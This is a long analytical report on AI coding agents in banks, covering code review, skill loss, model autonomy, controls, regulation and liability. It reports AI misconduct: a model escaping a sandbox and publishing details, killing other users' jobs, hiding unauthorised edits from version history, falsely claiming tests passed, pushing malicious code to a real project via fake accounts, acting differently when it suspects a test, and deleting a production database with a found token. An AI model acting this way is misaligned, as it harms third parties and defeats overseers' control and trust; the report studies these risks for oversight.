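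The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they took up AI tools, and adjusted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, less than the doubling in the raw count. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The extra speed did not cause a sudden collapse in quality, at least in a company that was keen on AI and did not limit staff spending on it.

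Review changed far more than the rate of reversals did.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests had meanwhile grown by a factor of 3.1. If the shares and the total are measured from roughly the same date, about nine times as many changes were going in without any human review (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11). People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but they could not keep up with the growth.

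The revert rate is a poor measure of the harm that could come from shipping code developers don't understand. It includes a fault only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of writing a fix. Anthropic's team can switch off a faulty feature without reverting any code, so the failure might never be counted as a revert, although it should appear among the incidents the team also tracks. If a change removes a payment run's check for duplicates, the run may work until the first duplicate arrives months later. By then the company will want to restore the check rather than undo the whole change.

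He and his colleagues say much the same about their own measures, which miss undetected defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. The company may also have been more likely to label a change as AI-written if it was safer. The gain in output was small in repositories created before 2022, so the study offers little reassurance about old payment software.

A revert rate doesn't measure whether developers understand their code. A team could understand less and less of its code over a year while the rate stayed flat, because nobody had yet needed to change the parts they no longer understood.

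Other companies show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight points lower. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and 46% on other changes. The early 2024 level predates any trace of AI tools in the data. Because both figures fell so far, AI authorship cannot be the whole explanation. Reviewers may have less time for everything, or may leave routine comments to an automated reviewer.

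When developers do review code, they often have AI explain the change. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or to guide their review. This can be an excellent way to read unfamiliar code, but a mistaken explanation could mislead reviewers about the change they are checking.

Some teams still have people review all their code. MacIver (2026), who develops a testing library with Claude's help, wrote in April that two people read all the code, first the developer who opens the pull request and then a colleague. They still caught laughable mistakes. Earlier, when MacIver gave Claude a detailed specification for how two programs should exchange messages, Claude decided it was too complicated and sent every message through a channel meant only for control signals. Newer models may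 well make fewer such mistakes. But having written the specification, MacIver knew at once that this was wrong, while a developer who had asked only for something that passed the tests might have accepted it.

### What happens to skill

Developers who use coding agents can ship good code for a while even if their own programming skills decline. But they need those skills when the agent is wrong, and by then they may have lost them or, if they are new to the job, never learned them.

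*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial by Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior developers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do much better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code.

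The trial was small, and participants took the quiz right after the task, so it did not measure what either group would remember a month later. The assistant was also a chatbot, not an agent. An agent leaves the learner even less to do, so I expect the loss to be larger with Claude Code, though the trial did not test that. The gap in debugging is the most worrying result for an employer, since debugging is much of what remains for people to do once an agent writes the code.

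For experienced developers, the risk is instead that they won't question an answer that looks right. Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences* describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong. The rate of correct answers among people with AI was 25 percentage points higher than among people without it when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when the AI was wrong.

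On those figures, people gain on average from an AI that is right more than about 38% of the time (15 ÷ 40). Current coding models do far better than that on most routine work, so a developer is not foolish to trust them. But when the AI was wrong, it misled people who would have solved the puzzle unaided, and nobody caught the mistake. A firm that employs developers partly to catch the agent's mistakes should care much more about those cases than about the average. Code does differ from puzzles in that developers can run tests, whereas the participants could only rethink their answers.

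Osmani, who co-wrote the October post, worries about this himself. He describes it happening in small, reasonable steps. A developer reads one answer properly, skims the next and looks only at the outline of the third. Eventually someone asks about a particular line and the developer can't explain it, even with the agent's help. The code looks immaculate and the tests pass, so the trouble appears only when the system has to change and nobody understands it.

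His remedies are modest. Before giving an agent serious work, he writes down his own guess at the answer, because a well-written solution makes it hard to imagine another. He asks what a passing test shows, since an agent can put the same mistake into the test and the code. He also recommends writing some code without an agent every week. No trial supports these habits, but they take little effort, and at least the first resembles what the better learners in Shen and Tamkin's study did when they kept thinking while the AI helped.

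It is less clear which skills a firm needs to protect. An Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code found that knowledge of the subject mattered more than coding skill. People who knew the field succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. On this evidence, a bank should worry more about its developers no longer knowing how a payment settles than about them forgetting Python. But many developers learned how payments settle by writing and repairing the software that settles them.

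### When no author can be asked

According to the October post, nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the product, meaning a working idea of how all its parts fit together, and nobody needs one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) omits "complete" from its headline, which makes the claim sound much more radical than it was. An engineer who wants to understand one part asks Claude to explain it. The explanation takes a few minutes and describes the current code, whereas documents written by people are often out of date.

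The obvious defence is that large codebases outgrew any one person long before AI. Shihipar told Willison that no one knows every branching part of a codebase. Code Simplicity's *Does code quality even matter anymore?* argues that a web browser has so many possible behaviours that a person or a model can understand it only as a set of parts. If that is right, big teams never had the complete mental model that the Claude Code team has given up, and having one was never the standard.

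I think this defence is right that nobody in a large team understood everything, but usually somebody had understood each piece, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. An engineer's post, mabl's *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026), describes how a change written by an agent passes its tests and looks right, but its nominal owner never forms the understanding that writing it would have required. They find this out when the change breaks and they don't know it well enough to debug it. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", so whoever merged a small or medium-sized change usually repairs it. An owner who never read the code has to start with Claude's explanation, possibly while customers are waiting.

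An author can also supply facts that are not in the code. In the payment run example, Claude can read the current version and report that nothing checks for duplicates. It cannot tell from the code alone whether someone decided the check was unnecessary, or an agent dropped it to save twenty minutes and nobody noticed. A human author might remember, but a new Claude session has no memory of the session that made the change unless somebody kept a record. Even asking the agent that did the work may not help. The developers whose agent put a feature in a separate module found that its explanation was plausible but wrong.

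Human authors can't always explain their code either. They forget, leave the company and invent tidy reasons for things they did in a rush. Plenty of banks depend on old programs whose authors retired years ago, and they have learned to change those programs slowly and test them heavily. But it took decades of staff turnover for the banks to lose the people who understood those programs, whereas if an agent writes code and nobody reads it, nobody at the company understands it even on the day it ships.

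Much of the missing knowledge is easy to save if someone asks for it when the code is written. Osmani has the agent list the choices and assumptions it made while working. A bank could keep that list with each pull request and require whoever is responsible for that part of the software to read it, even when they do not read every line of code. The list may leave things out, as Claude's reasoning sometimes does, so the bank should also test that person, for example by having them explain without Claude's help what the software will do if the same payment arrives twice.

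## How independently Mythos models act

Wu told Olson that Anthropic's models were meant to become more independent and proactive, and that Mythos "exhibits this". An independent model might work longer without help, start tasks nobody asked for, or exceed its permissions.

An agent might be asked to fix a rounding error in a bank's payment software. If it works through the night and has a tested fix ready by morning, that is presumably the kind of independence Wu was advertising. If it also rewrites the code that retries failed payments because that code looked fragile, it has taken on work it was not given. If the tests need a password it does not have, and it takes one from a colleague's folder, it has broken a limit. Only taking the password is a fault in itself, but the bank may well object to the rewritten code too, even if it is an improvement, because somebody now has to answer for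 a change nobody requested.

By December 2026 Mythos models could work for days at a time. In Anthropic's tests the newest one overstepped its limits far less often than the version released in June. But it suspected more often that it was in a test, so nobody can be sure how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary work.

### Which models customers could use

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. This ability would be as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure. Under the programme, called Project Glasswing, they could use it only for cybersecurity work.

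Only one Mythos model was available when the London event took place in May. A developer at a bank could have used it only if the bank was a partner, and even then the terms ruled out using it to write payment software. Most of the London customers therefore could not have used Mythos.

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners, is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic expects the two to behave about equally well, so the test results for Mythos 5 are also relevant to firms that use Fable 5 in Claude Code. Fable's extra safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. They might interrupt it if it began to attack a computer system without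 being asked, but probably not if it read a file it should have left alone.

Customers had had both models for three days when, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for everyone to comply, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the models returned on 1 July. A London bank already worried about depending on Anthropic could now also worry that the US government might cut off its access.

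Version 5.1 followed in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes much the same arrangement as in June. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### Working longer without help

Early testers of Mythos Preview said that for the first time they could "set and forget" a task of many hours. They described the task and how to verify progress, then came back later. The benefits were less clear when people worked with the model step by step, and some of them found it too slow. Customers therefore have a reason to supervise less that is separate from trust or fatigue, because they get more from the model when they leave it alone.

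The jobs have since grown larger. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5 had migrated a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mythos 5 spent over a week on largely autonomous genomics research. By November, Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

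Anthropic chose these examples and did not say how many comparable attempts failed. Most of them also have results that are fairly easy to check, because migrated software either runs or does not. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's advice to give Fable success criteria for checking its own results. Such criteria are easier to write for work like Nuro's overnight research than for much of what a bank does.

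Better models also make mistakes that are harder to find. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes subtly changed how existing software behaved, and that its notes assumed knowledge the reader did not have. Several said that progress now depended less on the model than on how fast they could verify its work. The company's reliability engineers still would not let it work on live systems unsupervised, because it often mistook correlation for causation and stuck to its first explanation of a fault.

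Those observations date from April, and testers found that the 5.2 models communicated more clearly. But the June model had related faults in the reports a developer relies on when coming back in the morning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a case in which Claude reported a production release as healthy without checking it enough, and another in which it said it had tested its work end to end when it had not.

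### Starting things unasked

There is much less evidence about how often Mythos models start work that nobody requested. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview would "occasionally" do more than the user had asked, but gave no rate. A test that scores only whether the model finished its task would probably miss this extra work, and might reward a model for fixing an extra bug.

One experiment suggests that the model has little tendency to start its own projects. Anthropic connected two copies of the same model, told them they could act freely and let them exchange 30 messages, 200 times per model tested. Some pairs invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns. Half of the Mythos Preview conversations were mainly about the model's uncertainty over its own experience, and many ended in a circular discussion of how to stop. But a conversation with no goal is a poor test of how an agent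 would act in a codebase full of visible defects, where it might find plenty to start.

Much of what Anthropic sells as proactive behaviour comes from its products rather than its models. A routine or a Claude Tag session can start work overnight, but only because somebody told it what to watch for, and the bank can hold that person responsible for the instruction. When an agent widens a job on its own, as with the retry code, nobody has given that instruction, and a bank has most reason to forbid this kind of initiative.

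During a test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape a closed environment and send the researcher a message. The model escaped and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. Nobody had asked it to publish those details, which could have helped an attacker.

### Going beyond what was permitted

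Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked it to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits would not appear in the version history.

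The lost jobs were more expensive, but the missing history would alarm an auditor more, because a bank relies on that record to find out what its agents did. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of such concealment in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none with the final version. The company was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish a user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim of its own. That is reassuring about what a much more capable model might do, but a bank with incomplete records has the same problem whatever the model was trying to do.

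Anthropic said Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that most reliably acted as intended, but that it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous mountains. Similarly, a firm can face more risk from a more reliable agent if it gives that agent longer jobs and wider access.

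Outside tests also found that Mythos Preview broke rules less often than the other models tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five models cybersecurity exercises with clear rules and looked for runs in which the models broke them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 7.8% for Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought that training made a substantial difference. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

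Mythos 5 did much worse in July, when AISI gave it a simulated network to attack, with internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

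The whole exercise involved seven models and 122 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Mythos 5's 43 runs are among the 122, it took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs, and the other six models together did so in about 1% of theirs (1 of 79). Mythos 5's higher total was therefore not just a result of AISI running it more often.

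The incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent would do something so serious, because a bank's coding agent would not have instructions to attack anything and Fable 5 comes with the safeguards that AISI had switched off. But the underlying mistake, in which the model treated a stranger's project as part of its task, could easily occur in ordinary work. The agent that tried to cancel a colleague's job on a shared cluster made a milder version of it.

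Anthropic then reported a large improvement. It tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, in more than 1,800 scenarios, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. The models could solve most of the tasks only by getting out of the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results.

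| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied, differing by about four scenarios in 1,800. On this test, a customer who chooses the more capable model no longer gets one more inclined to leave its sandbox. The figure for Mythos 5 is more concerning in retrospect because Fable 5 is the same model, and firms had been using it in Claude Code over the summer.

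These percentages come from scenarios that Anthropic built to tempt the models, so they aren't rates for everyday jobs. An agent can finish most programming tasks with the files and permissions it already has. The comparison between models is more useful than any single number, as long as the models behave in the test as they would at work.

### Models that suspect a test

That condition is in doubt. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (early December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had also found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and conceded that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

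In its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to act consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Claude can still consider the possibility, just as a careful employee may wonder whether an odd email is a security exercise but handle it exactly as if it were real.

Some evidence suggests that the suspicion affects what the model does. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a result from Anthropic's report on the 5.2 models. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether it was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. Anthropic judged that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates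 how the choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse.

The size of that effect could matter a great deal. Suppose a model oversteps in 3% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate is

0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 3.7%.

If it has the same suspicion in only 10% of real jobs that offer a similar temptation, its rate there is

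0.10 × 3% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18%.

The test results would look excellent, but the customer would have a serious problem. The 3%, 20% and 10% figures are invented, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves so differently when it doesn't suspect a test. But a test in which the model is nearly always suspicious includes few cases that could rule this out.

The error could also be in the opposite direction, because a model may take more liberties when it thinks its surroundings are not real. This seems to have happened in the July incident. Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably genuine, but still concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the situation for AISI, in which the model frequently decided,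 for reasons that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated.

Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation may have been partly an excuse, rather than just confusion about an artificial setting. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm real people, and it frequently attacked in situations where it had said yes. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

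More realistic tests should help. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic now builds some scenarios from transcripts of its staff's real work, with realistic infrastructure around them. The company accepts that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers think. A customer has one advantage over Anthropic here, because its own agents' ordinary work is not a test. If it keeps good enough records of that work, it can see the behaviour it wants to know about.

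### What the low risk rating covers

Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low, up from "very low" for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. In its September report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic said it had raised the rating because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It kept the rating at low in November despite the sharp fall in the sandbox results. This seems right given the doubts about what such tests can show.

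The rating rests on claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the faults it knows about should do little harm, and that a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed. It expects monitoring, sandboxes and code review to stop most of the worst outcomes if something does go wrong. For Mythos 5.2, the company also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, and studies of the model's internal workings. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release.

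Anthropic assessed what had changed in the new model rather than rebuilding this argument. Mythos 5.2 is better at acting covertly than its predecessors, which weakens some of the claims, but not enough, in Anthropic's view, to change the conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that this method makes it easy to dismiss each small change and keep using an argument that is no longer credible. With three new versions between June and November, that could happen quite quickly.

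The "low" rating refers to the risk of catastrophic harm, though a bank might read it as the chance that its agent will do something it should not. A deleted payments table would not count towards it. Anthropic also considers a catastrophe less likely to start with a customer than inside Anthropic, so much of the August argument concerns how the company monitors its own staff's agents, and customers do not get that monitoring by buying the model.

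Anthropic gave the first Mythos customers more practical advice in April, when it still rated the risk as very low. It urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm, and said auto mode would reduce the danger but probably not remove it.

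## Which controls business customers have, and who answers for mistakes

A bank that follows Anthropic's advice to keep Mythos models away from hard-to-reverse actions needs a way to enforce that restriction. Wu's reply to Olson implied that customers already had good controls and that Anthropic had explained them badly. This was partly right, since in May 2026 an administrator could very probably keep staff out of auto mode and forbid particular commands. But the controls Anthropic announced at the London event were early versions for a different product.

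### What a bank could control in May 2026

| Control | What it limits | Who sets it | Available on 19 May 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed settings for auto mode | The mode in which sessions start, and whether staff can use auto mode | Administrator | Very probably |
| Deny rules | Particular tools or commands, in every permission mode | Administrator or developer | Very probably |
| Self-hosted sandbox | Where an agent's commands run and what they can reach | Customer, sometimes through a hosting company | Announced that day, as a public beta |
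| MCP tunnel | How an agent reaches internal systems | Administrator | Announced that day, as a research preview |
| Credentials the agent can use but not read | What an agent can copy or leak | Customer, through some hosting companies | Announced that day, with the sandboxes |
| Separate identity for the agent | Nothing, but it separates the agent's actions from a person's | Customer | Unclear; Shihipar described it in July |
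| Activity logs | Nothing, but they record what happened | Customer | Yes, on machines the customer already logged |

A developer can change mode during a session, so setting the starting mode is not enough to keep staff in manual mode. The bank also has to turn auto mode off and block the mode that skips permissions. Anthropic's August announcement describes the auto mode settings but doesn't include the date they were introduced. Companies on the Team plan had had auto mode since March, and they could probably switch it off from the start, since it would be strange to release it to them without that option.

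According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules block an action in every mode, even the one that skips permissions. An administrator can also write an "ask" rule, which stops Claude Code from approving an action automatically in any mode. A bank could put one on the command that releases software, so that agents in auto mode still wait for a person to approve the release. For unattended scripts, a locked-down mode refuses any action that would normally need approval, unless the bank has allowed it in advance or an installed add-on approves it.

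A deny rule covers one way of doing something, though, and an agent may find another. If the rule forbids a hosting company's delete command, the agent might send the same request straight to the company's servers. By August, administrators could also add to a list of actions that auto mode's classifier must never approve, even if the user asks for them. Anthropic described this list as a recent improvement, so it may not have existed in May. The classifier can consider what an action would do, whereas a deny rule only matches how Claude has written it. But a developer can avoid the list by leaving auto mode, so a careful bank would use both the list and deny rules.

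Claude Code now has a setting that makes it ask, in every mode, before running a command that reads files outside the project. This makes it harder for an agent to pick up a password from elsewhere on a developer's machine. The setting requires version 2.1.257, so it was not available to the London customers in mid-July, when the newest version was 2.1.205. The bank developer who wanted more controls was therefore asking for something reasonable, and better documentation would not have supplied it.

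Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes the controls from the London event in more detail. A customer can run the sandbox on its own machines or with a host such as Cloudflare or Vercel. For an MCP tunnel, the customer installs a small gateway that makes one outgoing, encrypted connection, so the customer doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. Vercel's firewall can also add a password to a request as it leaves the sandbox. The agent never sees the password, so it cannot copy or leak it, but it can still do anything the password permits.

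These are good controls for a bank that builds its own agents on Anthropic's service, but the developers in London were complaining about Claude Code, a different product. A bank could already run Claude Code in its own closed environment, and the announcement did not make that easier. As The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* pointed out, Anthropic also kept some control of the agent, so an outage on its servers would stop the work wherever the sandbox was.

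Wu's reply was weakest on identity and records. Claude Code on a developer's laptop can often use whatever access the developer has, so a payment system's log may show the developer's name beside a command that the agent chose. An administrator who read all the documentation in May would have learned how to block that command, but might still have struggled to prove afterwards whether the developer or the agent had chosen it.

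### What regulators expect of a bank

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, requires a firm to know who is responsible for an agent, but a person does not have to approve each of the agent's actions. Under the Senior Managers regime, named executives are personally accountable for parts of a firm and must take "reasonable steps" to manage the risks in their area.

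The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, applied this to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the AI. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". The FCA can fine or publicly censure a firm that breaks the rules, bring prosecutions, and ban individuals from regulated work.

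Much of that statement is about agents that handle customers' money directly. For example, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should consider whether to accept payment instructions from a customer's agent. A coding agent fits more clearly within the guidance the FCA published on 19 October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists third-party tools and tools that staff use to support decisions among those the guidance covers.

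The October guidance creates no new rules, but it gives a fair idea of what a supervisor would ask:

- **A named person.** The firm should be able to explain who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).
- **Records.** Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports. Others had deployed tools first and worked out the governance later, so staff had no clear route for raising a problem.
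- **Outside suppliers.** The existing rules on outsourcing, operational resilience and model risk already apply to AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. This doesn't help the case for permission prompts, since a developer who approves nearly all of them is close to ticking boxes. A bank could satisfy the guidance with fewer approvals if the people giving them had time to read and authority to refuse, but not by switching on auto mode and assuming Anthropic had dealt with the risk.

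Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, so firms may soon have to report more of what goes wrong. A bank can report a near-miss only if it notices one, and if an agent makes a dangerous change and later reverses it, the session's record may be the only trace. Finding near-misses is a better reason to keep these records than the hope that they will explain Claude's reasoning.

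Few people in the industry want to change who is accountable. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) summarises a review by Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the regulator. No respondent argued for changing the Senior Managers regime's accountability model, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). Mills agreed that the model worked for several of the ways people and AI divide a task, but wanted the FCA to clarify how it applies when decisions are spread across several systems. He also wanted firms to monitor results continuously instead of validating a system once. A single validation in the spring would have missed the later change to Claude Code's default.

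Parliament may still simplify the regime. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) described a bill, then in the House of Lords, that would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute. In July the firm expected the bill to become law by the end of the year, but was unsure how political changes in Downing Street would affect it.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. The firm must record technology incidents and report the major ones, and it stays fully responsible for complying when it buys technology from a supplier. Some suppliers offer extra contract terms to help. The translation company DeepL promises in its *DORA Addendum* to cooperate with supervisors and support customers during relevant incidents. A bank would want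 the same promise from Anthropic.

The developer who spoke to Olson worked for a Wall Street bank, so American rules probably mattered most. In 2023 the main US banking regulators jointly told banks that using an outside supplier does not reduce their responsibility, and that the board has to oversee the risk. They also told banks to document how they manage their suppliers. Unlike the British regime, which holds one executive responsible for each area, the American guidance relies on the board and management. Both the American guidance and DORA are older than Claude Code, so a bank has to work out for itself how they apply to an agent that rewrites software overnight.

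The bank developer's employer was evidently not the only firm facing this question. Legal 500 reports that in a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The firms that answered may not be typical of the sector.

### What Anthropic's contract leaves with the customer

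A regulated bank is fully responsible for its agents and can pass very little of the cost of a mistake on to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, and for judging whether Claude's output suits its purpose and where a person should review it. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that the output is accurate or error-free.

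If a bank won a claim anyway, Anthropic would owe at most the fees the bank had paid over the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits, revenue or data. These limits apply even to negligence, as far as the law allows. The same limits protect the customer if Anthropic has a claim against it.

Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $2 million a year, and an agent's mistake costs the bank $3 million in repairs and $7 million in lost business. The contract excludes liability for lost business. The bank could recover at most $2 million of the repair costs, and only if it could show that Anthropic was liable for them. The bank would bear the remaining $8 million or more.

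Anthropic protects customers against one kind of third-party claim: that their permitted use of Claude infringed the third party's intellectual property. Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, and the usual limits do not apply. A shopkeeper whose payment failed has no such claim, so the bank would have to deal with the shopkeeper without Anthropic's help.

Anthropic's terms are harsher for beta and preview services. The *Service Specific Terms*, as they stood in November, limit the company's liability for such services to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less, and warn that they may not be suitable for production use. Self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels were both in beta or preview when Anthropic announced them in London. Executives who found these new controls reassuring would have had less contractual protection if the controls failed than if an ordinary part of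 the service did.

A bank that lost access to Fable or Mythos in June would probably have had no claim against Anthropic. The commercial terms let Anthropic suspend a service that the law prohibits it from providing, and exclude liability for any resulting losses.

Software companies commonly limit their liability like this, and a vendor would struggle to sell a general tool cheaply while insuring every customer's systems. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, since both sides can sign an amendment. Smaller customers presumably accept the standard terms. The FCA has also suggested that firms consider cyber insurance, according to Mondaq. A bank should check whether its policy covers damage by its own agent, which may not count as a cyberattack.

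### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, another company's coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude Code's settings did not affect what happened.

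In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes an agent doing a routine job in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the database and its attached backups were gone.

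The agent's credentials allowed this even though its instructions prohibited it. One rule was never to run destructive version-control commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Models' explanations after the fact are not very reliable, but Railway had the request itself, so this one isn't needed to see what went wrong. The case is good evidence for Crane's conclusion that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems an agent calls have to enforce the limits.

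Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that customers could already create narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project, but conceded that the process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave the token more power than the work required. A safe option apparently existed, but PocketOS had little chance of noticing it.

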